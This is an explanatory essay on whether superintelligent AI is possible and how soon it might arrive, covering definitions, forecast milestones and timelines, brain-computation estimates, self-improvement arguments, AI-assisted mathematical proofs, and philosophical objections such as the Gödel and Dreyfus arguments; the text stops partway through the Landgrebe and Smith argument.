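# Superintelligent AI: whether it is possible and how soon it could come

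## What "superintelligent", "possible" and "imminent" mean

Superintelligent AI is hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to negotiating. Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone could build it, and forecasters, AI companies and governments now argue over when it could arrive. People often confuse the two questions, treating a proof that superintelligence can exist as a reason to expect it soon.

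### Superintelligence and its neighbours

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills to wisdom and creativity in science. Under this definition, the intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

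Superhuman skill in a single field is not superintelligence either. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gives chess as the standard example on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). A computer playing alone now easily beats a human-computer team, and the best the human can do is avoid harming the team by deferring to the machine on every move. A chess program cannot draft a contract, however, and while general-purpose AI models can do a much wider range of tasks, their abilities are uneven. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that AI may stay "jagged", exceptional in some domains and weak in others.

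Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary in strictness. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, uses a stricter definition. Under it, an AGI must be on sale, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

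In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers cannot say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they know when they are well inside it and when they have left it. Ord thinks the vagueness of "AGI" does little harm when AGI is far off but a good deal when it is close, and that it is already debatable whether we have reached it.

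### Five claims

Someone who calls superintelligence possible may mean any of several things. In rough order of strength:

1. Superintelligence is compatible with logic and the laws of physics.
2. Some engineering path leads to it, by steps that people could carry out.
3. An extension of current AI methods leads to it.
4. That path is affordable.
5. Someone will probably complete it by a stated date.

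"Possible in principle" means only the first of these. The order is not strictly logical, since superintelligence could arrive by a stated date through a method nobody has invented yet.

A crewed voyage to another star, for comparison, is possible in principle but not remotely imminent. No law of physics forbids it. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, and a ship travelling at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second, would need about 75,000 years to reach it. Engineers have sketched faster ships, including ones driven by nuclear explosions, so there may even be a way to build one. But existing rockets are no use for such a voyage, no government has budgeted for anything better, and few people would believe a forecast that a crew will arrive this century.

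Each claim requires different evidence. Physics, the theory of computation and the existence of human brains are evidence about whether superintelligence is physically possible. Showing an engineering path requires a design, or at least a list of parts that someone has reason to think will work. Bostrom attempted such a list in 1998, estimating the brain's processing power and discussing the learning rules and starting architecture that a brain-like machine would need. Evidence about current methods comes from the systems themselves, mainly from whether their weaknesses shrink with further training. Affordability depends on chip output, electricity and what investors will pay. Predicting a date requires all of this evidence, along with rates of progress, the intentions of the people involved and some allowance for delay. Bostrom wrote that studies of physical feasibility show at best what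 will happen if people want it to happen, and that even then they do not show when.

Public statements tend to combine the claims. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. His cost estimate could be right even if his date is wrong.

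### How developers make current models

Most leading AI systems today are large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each error to make later predictions slightly better. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a computer or another model can score, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Developers then turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The agent writes a command, receives the result and chooses its next step, and it can repeat this cycle for hours.

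Forecasters measure the effort that goes into training an AI system as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used. Effective compute adjusts that figure for better algorithms, which need fewer operations to reach the same performance.

### The milestones

"AGI" is too vague for much of the forecasting literature, so forecasters have replaced it with a series of narrower terms for increasingly capable AI. The most widely discussed series comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the series in detail. The series starts with AI that can do AI research, because such AI might speed up progress toward all the later stages.

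| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The AI can do all of an AI company's research and development without human researchers, and it chooses and interprets experiments as well as the company's best researcher. |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | The AI is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. |
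| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | In almost every kind of cognitive work, the AI equals or beats the leading human experts. |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | The AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

A superhuman AI researcher differs from an automated coder in its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with perfect coders but poor research taste would run experiments quickly but choose the wrong ones.

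The "twice the gap" rule has a definite meaning. Write *s* for ability in standard deviations from the human median. For the superintelligent AI researcher the AI Futures Project requires

*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)].

Since the median is zero, *s*(AI) is three times *s*(best human). If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. No human population extends that far, so the upper end of the scale is an extrapolation, and it would be hard to tell in practice whether a system had reached six or nine.

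A more concrete test for TED-AI is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, though not necessarily all at once. The term comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), which also requires the AI to work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher probably falls below TED-AI, because dominating experts in every field requires fixing every weakness, including poor vision, and AI research may not require that. One reader objected that an engineer in the chip supply chain knows things about a particular operation that no AI could know without learning on site, so a literal reading could put TED-AI long after AI had overtaken people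 at everything important. Greenblatt replied that he now disregards such job-specific experience.

Cotra estimates that for forecasts in the range of a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median. Her own milestones for AI research are an example. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make some progress, however slow, without any humans, which she expects within a couple of years. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would hurt progress more than removing the people, which she expects perhaps a couple of years later. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would help, which she expects within one more year. Any of the three could be called "AI that does AI research", so a forecast for it could be anywhere from about two years to about five.

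### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Forecasters usually summarise it with the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile, which are the dates by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI will have reached the milestone.

A single year conveys very little of a forecast. Forethought reproduces a forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom many regard as a leading voice for early dates. His most likely single year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that TED-AI will exist by then. His 10th percentile is 2027, his median is 2030, and his 90th percentile is after 2050. The distribution has a long tail of later dates, as nearly all such forecasts do, because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than now but can slip by decades. A December 2025 forecast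 for the automated coder by Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, is skewed in the same way, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

A forecast with a late median can still include a real chance of early arrival. Suppose superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year from 2027 on, if it has not arrived already, and the total probability reaches 50% at the end of 2045. The yearly chance is then about 3.6%. The total by the end of 2030, after four years, is 1 − 0.964⁴, or roughly 14%, and the 90th percentile falls around 2090. A forecaster can therefore consistently give a median of 2045 and a 10% chance by 2030. She just thinks arrival is a little less likely in the first few years than a constant yearly chance would make it.

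Published forecasts pair years with probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer of 1,714 respondents was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, though a question about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50% chance by 2116. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. The average doesn't show how much respondents disagree. A combined 10% could mean that everyone thinks the chance is 10%, or that a tenth of them are nearly certain and the rest dismiss it.

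An event is imminent if it has a substantial probability of happening within the next five years, which from December 2026 means by the end of 2031. An event can be imminent even if a forecaster's median date for it is later than that. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he still gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He defines transformative AI as AI able to seize control of the world and to double the rate of scientific progress. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he would not rule it out within nine months.

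Timelines also need a date, because forecasters revise them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half during that quarter.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many forecasts are conditional. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel's dates assume that this will happen: a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates the result. These overall figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

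Forecasts also commonly assume that there will be no deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project announced in mid-2026 that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention. Its members had been inconsistent about this before. On that assumption, one member, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. A reader who accepts Halstead's estimate, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut it to 20%, would put the overall chance at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

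### Existence, use and takeoff

The date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, can be long before the date it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues add a third date, when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so AI may not have the same lag. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires the system to be on sale, which makes the date somewhat later.

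Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a forecast of when it starts does not determine how long it will last. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers only the time until an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, not the time from there to superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. On those numbers, an automated coder in 2030 could lead to superintelligence in 2031, or there could still be no superintelligence by 2040. A forecaster can also be confident about how long takeoff will last but unsure when it will start. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom expected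 superintelligence shortly after human-level AI, but said it was difficult to predict how long human-level AI would take.

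## The argument that superintelligence is possible

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether there are "imaginable digital computers" that could pass for a person in a written conversation. He set aside the computers of his day, so his question was about possibility in principle. Later writers extended it to machines that would do better than people. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

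1. The brain, a physical system, produces human intelligence.
2. Another physical system could do what the brain does, by emulating it or by other means.
3. Human intelligence is not the highest level that physics allows.
4. Systems with more than human intelligence are therefore possible.

Anyone who accepts that physics allows intelligence greater than ours has already accepted most of the conclusion. The claims about the brain rule out the view that intelligence depends on something no machine could have. The conclusion would be true even if machines could only be slightly more intelligent than any human, which would not make them superintelligent. So it also matters how far intelligence can exceed the human level.

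Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far a machine must surpass humans. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers set a stricter standard in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The choice of definition affects the argument only if intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level.

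### The brain as a physical system

Chalmers calls the brain a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and strokes, injuries and anaesthetics change or stop thought by changing the brain.

Someone who believes in a nonphysical mind can resist this premise, but only by also holding that this mind influences what the brain does and that no one could create or imitate that influence artificially. Without such influence, the nonphysical mind would make no difference to how well a person reasons or speaks. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for a version this strong. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

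In this argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that produced better proofs and plans than any person would transform the world even if it were not conscious and philosophers did not agree that it understood anything.

### Emulation and other routes

Turing supported the claim that another system could do what the brain does mainly by explaining universal machines. A discrete-state machine jumps between distinct states. His example is a wheel that turns 120 degrees every second unless a lever stops it. A small table gives the wheel's next state for each combination of current state and lever position. A digital computer can reproduce the wheel's behaviour by storing this table and looking up each next state. With enough storage and speed, the same computer can do this for any discrete-state machine, given a new program for each one.

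Turing acknowledged that the brain is not a discrete-state machine. Nerve impulses vary continuously, and a small error in the size of one impulse can make a large difference to the size of the next. But he argued that a digital computer can match a continuous machine without predicting its exact output. Suppose an interrogator asks a differential analyser, a type of analogue calculator, for the value of π. Its answer will be slightly off, and no digital computer could predict by how much. But the computer could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 a little over half the time, and the interrogator could not tell the two machines apart. By the same reasoning, an emulated brain need not have exactly the thoughts the original would have had, as long as it thinks equally well.

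Chalmers's emulation argument is that computers can simulate even the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and the brain consists of physical processes, so a close enough simulation would behave roughly as a person does. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that the artificial system need not be a computer. If neurons use some special physical process, engineers could in principle build devices that use it too. Superintelligence could therefore still be possible if Penrose were right, but we would learn much less about how to reach it from progress with ordinary computers.

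Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and faster. Evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat, but this is mainly a reason to think the job is difficult. Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would try many versions and keep those that learned well. Turing hoped this would be quicker than natural selection, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement. Both proposals are much closer than brain emulation to how companies now train AI.

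### How much computing the brain does

The possibility of superintelligence would have little practical importance if matching the brain took more computation than any machine could perform. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the amount needed. He gave his estimates in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations per second.

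The method he trusts most is to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross them each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Another method scales up from the retina, a part of the brain that scientists understand fairly well. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's million output cells each require about ten edge or motion detections a second, at 100 calculations per detection, for a total of 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass or synapses, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Newer neural-network models of retinal cells use far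 more arithmetic, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats these higher figures as weak evidence, partly because the networks may do much more arithmetic than the retina's task requires.

Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. So a machine that could probably match the brain's rate of arithmetic already existed in 2020.

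Besides fast arithmetic, matching a brain takes memory, which Carlsmith's estimates leave out, and the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's estimates remove one reason for thinking that only a brain could do what a brain does, but they don't show how to write the software.

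### Room above the human level

Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if people were already about as intelligent as anything can be, since evolution would have to have reached the upper limit only recently. The brain also developed under constraints that have little to do with thinking well. It has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, and grow and maintain itself from a genome that can hold no more than about a gigabyte of information. Its components are slow and unreliable, and natural selection can only modify existing designs. Carlsmith lists constraints like these as reasons to expect that engineers could do what the brain does with less computation than its complexity suggests. They are equally good reasons to doubt that the brain is the best possible design, though they do not show how much better another could be.

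A more careful sceptic might say that humans are at a local maximum, where every small change makes a mind worse even though better minds are possible. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that improvement is unlikely to be blocked in all of them. Designers can also try a very different design that looks promising, while evolution has to reach it by small steps.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Unlike his 1998 definition, the one in the book could in principle include an organisation, though no existing organisation comes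 close to meeting it.

Physical comparisons are easiest for speed:

| | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | about 200 firings a second at peak | about 2 billion clock cycles a second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | up to about 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second (light) | 2.5 million |
| Power | about 20 watts | 100 million watts for a large data centre | 5 million |

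In 1950, Turing estimated that electronic parts were about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and Good expected them to become a million times faster. These figures compare the speeds of individual parts, not of thinking, because a chip does very little in one clock cycle and billions of neurons work at once. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with huge numbers of components working together. The chips that run today's AI models are built this way.

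An emulated brain that ran 10,000 times faster than the original would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. It would have to wait as long as anyone else for a cell culture to grow or a customer to reply, so its speed would help far more in pure mathematics than in drug testing.

Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be. If its most distant parts must exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, nerve fibres at 120 metres a second would restrict it to about 60 centimetres across. Light would allow 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 through optical fibre, so a machine could add components on a scale that no animal could.

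Collective superintelligence depends on copying. A human expert takes decades to train and can't work in two places at once, but a developer that has trained one model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Bostrom thought that collectives do best on problems that can be divided into parts. A thousand mediocre physicists would not necessarily have discovered general relativity, however well they cooperated.

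Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. Bostrom's case for it rests largely on a comparison with other animals. Chimpanzees lack complex language and long-range planning, and more time or more companions would not enable them to do physics. Sceptics doubt that a similar step exists above humans, and comparing hardware cannot settle the question. Even if they are right, superintelligence may still be possible. A million copies of an excellent researcher, each running a hundred times faster than a person, could be much better than the best humans at a very wide range of tasks, even if every thought they had was one a human could have. Chalmers would not count the speed as extra intelligence, although he agrees that a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

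### What thermodynamics allows

Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins:

*kT* ln 2 ≈ (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

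The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Carlsmith uses this as a rough upper limit on the computation that could be needed to match the brain, although he does not consider the reasoning conclusive. The same limit applies to any machine that uses 20 watts at that temperature and erases information as it works. This limit is about seven million times his central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

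The calculation shows that thermodynamics puts no obvious ceiling at the level of the human brain. It does not show that a 20-watt machine could be seven million times as intelligent as a person, mainly because nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of extra computation would add. The two numbers are also in different units, since a single arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip involves erasing many bits. Present chips use far more energy per bit than the minimum, and nobody has shown how to build a practical computer that comes close to it. The bound is not a firm upper limit either. A machine can use more than 20 watts. The principle also applies to erasure, and a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in theory avoid most of it.

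### Whether better minds would design better minds

A system can be possible in principle even if nobody knows how to build it, but Chalmers also describes a route from human-level AI to more intelligent systems. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual method, is not obviously extendible, since it is unclear how people could easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

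Brain emulation is hard to extend beyond the human level, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average mind, though it could run faster. Emulation is therefore a good reason to think that a machine could equal us, but a poor one to think that it could be smarter. Machine learning is easier to extend, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the human level. Chalmers expects the two to help each other, because fast emulated researchers could look for an extendible method.

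Good had argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines. Chalmers identifies the assumption behind this as a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. Suppose instead that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total then levels off at

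1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

and the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations there are.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway improvement. A more intelligent system might not be a better designer at all. He still finds some version of the thesis plausible, because modest differences between people can have large effects on what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while the average person has designed nothing comparable. However, one exceptional inventor is weak evidence for a general law. If the thesis is false, AI systems might be unable to reach superintelligence by redesigning themselves, but the physical limits on intelligence would be no lower, and researchers might still build superintelligence through larger machines or new ideas.

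The percentages also assume a single scale of intelligence, which may not exist. Chalmers shows that the argument works without one if some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, and other abilities tend to rise with it. He leaves open how closely different abilities rise together in machines, as opposed to people.

### Superhuman results in mathematics

If a machine outperforms every human at a task, human ability is not the limit for that task. Chess programs surpassed all human players long ago, but chess is a small, closed game. Mathematics is a more interesting case because a proof can require new concepts and connections between distant fields.

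On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company stated its results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Human mathematicians were close behind or level. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had described his progress with Levent Alpöge on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. In October, experts worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose implications one mathematician called "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

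A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. By Anthropic's account, an earlier attempt by its model Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but produced a new related result. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, then found a proof together with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it on 21 November.

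Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the result is clearly beyond what the best of them had managed without AI. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge and how much to the AI. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, so the proof is better evidence about a mathematician working with an AI than about an AI by itself. The proof's length also suggests speed as much as depth, since someone who wrote 100 lines of Lean every day would need more than 450 years to write 17 million.

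Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because software can check proofs. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean, a proof-checking program, tests whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, which is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. A system can therefore make and discard huge numbers of attempts, and its developers can train it on reliable scores. No program can check in seconds whether a negotiating position was wise or a company's strategy will work. Those judgements may depend on private information, other people's reactions and results that take years to appear.

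Even within mathematics, the work on the Riemann hypothesis was uneven. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The collaboration that settled the field's most famous problem had not yet managed to explain its proof, which any good mathematician can do for a colleague.

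## Arguments that it is impossible, and the replies

Anyone arguing that superintelligent AI is impossible has to identify a barrier that stops machines but not brains. A barrier that applied equally to brains would also rule out human intelligence, which already exists.

Someone could instead argue that intelligence has a limit just above the human level, for brains and machines alike. The usual reason given is computational complexity, since the computation needed to solve many problems rises steeply as they grow. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks this is very unlikely to stop AI from outperforming people, because a machine can use extra resources and a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. For example, chess programs beat grandmasters even though the game is far too large for either to search completely.

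### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem shows that the mind is not a computer. Roger Penrose defended versions of this argument in two books, and it is the main basis for his claim that the brain relies on non-computable physics.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent system S that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S did prove G, it would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system cannot prove both, so S does not prove G. G is therefore true, since it amounts to that claim.

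Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to a machine that prints truths of arithmetic. The machine follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system, and it can never print that system's G. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine cannot. Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the new machine corresponds to a new system with its own G.

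The weak step is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove this too. To assert G itself, a person must know that S is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge about a simple system that logicians designed. But Lucas's opponent thinks S describes the person's own mind, so the person would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they cannot prove their own consistency either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

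People might also be inconsistent, in which case the theorem does not apply to them. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a truly inconsistent machine might believe anything, whereas people do not believe, for example, that they live on Mars. However, our reasoning could contain a contradiction too deep for anyone to notice, or we could reason by a logic in which contradictions do less damage. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think, but even if we do, that assumption could be false.

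The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that writing down a system's G requires understanding the system in detail. The system that matches a human mind, if there is one, may be far too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help.

Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ is supposed to capture my reasoning, and it cannot prove that sentence. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture all my reasoning.

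Chalmers considers the claim to know one's own soundness the most vulnerable part of this version. The computer scientist Drew McDermott questions this claim by citing Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which nobody refuted until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only their "unassailable" conclusions need to be sound, but McDermott found "unassailable" too vague.

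Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, but his theorem does not show which is true.

Even if Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would matter little for superintelligence. Lucas wrote that it makes the mind better than a given machine in one respect, not better overall. A machine that could not recognise one truth about itself might still outdo every mathematician at everything else. Current AI models are also poor examples of Lucas's machine, because their assertions include guesses, contradictions and revisions, and so are not the theorems of a consistent formal system.

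### Skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, attacked the AI research of his time in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs at that point consisted of explicit facts and rules for manipulating them. Dreyfus thought human skill was nothing like this. An experienced driver does not consult a rule about when to change gear, and a chess master sees a promising move without working through all the alternatives. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules and become experts by ceasing to rely on them.

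Common sense is even harder to capture in rules. Almost any fact can matter in some situation, so a program needs rules for deciding which facts are relevant. Those rules have exceptions too, so the program needs further rules for applying them, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and years of practice in a shared world, so what matters in a situation is usually obvious to them before they start to reason.

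Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Programs that relied on them did useful work in narrow fields but failed in everyday situations their programmers had not foreseen, and decades of work on writing down common sense did not fix this. But a machine can beat human experts without thinking the way they do. A chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching roughly 200 million positions a second, without anything like a master's intuition.

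The argument is much weaker against trained neural networks, because nobody writes rules of relevance for them. Training gives them skills that their developers cannot state as rules, which is close to Dreyfus's description of expertise. He later accepted that his objection to explicit rules does not apply to networks, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs. Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text, without having bodies.

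Having a body may still matter for physical skills such as nursing or carpentry. But it is hard to see why lacking one would prevent a machine from excelling at mathematics or programming, and engineers can give a machine a body if it needs one. Dreyfus also warned that an early success need not be a first step toward general intelligence, but that is an objection to forecasts rather than to the possibility of superintelligence.

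### Modelling complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim outright that human-level AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a revised edition of a 2022 book, give mathematical reasons. In outline:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour.
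3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is superintelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on its long history as well as its latest state, and for which averages over time and space leave out essential information. Statistics about its past are therefore a poor guide to its future. Turbulent flow is one of the simplest examples. They argue that even an approximate model of such a system will fail, because the model's errors grow exponentially.

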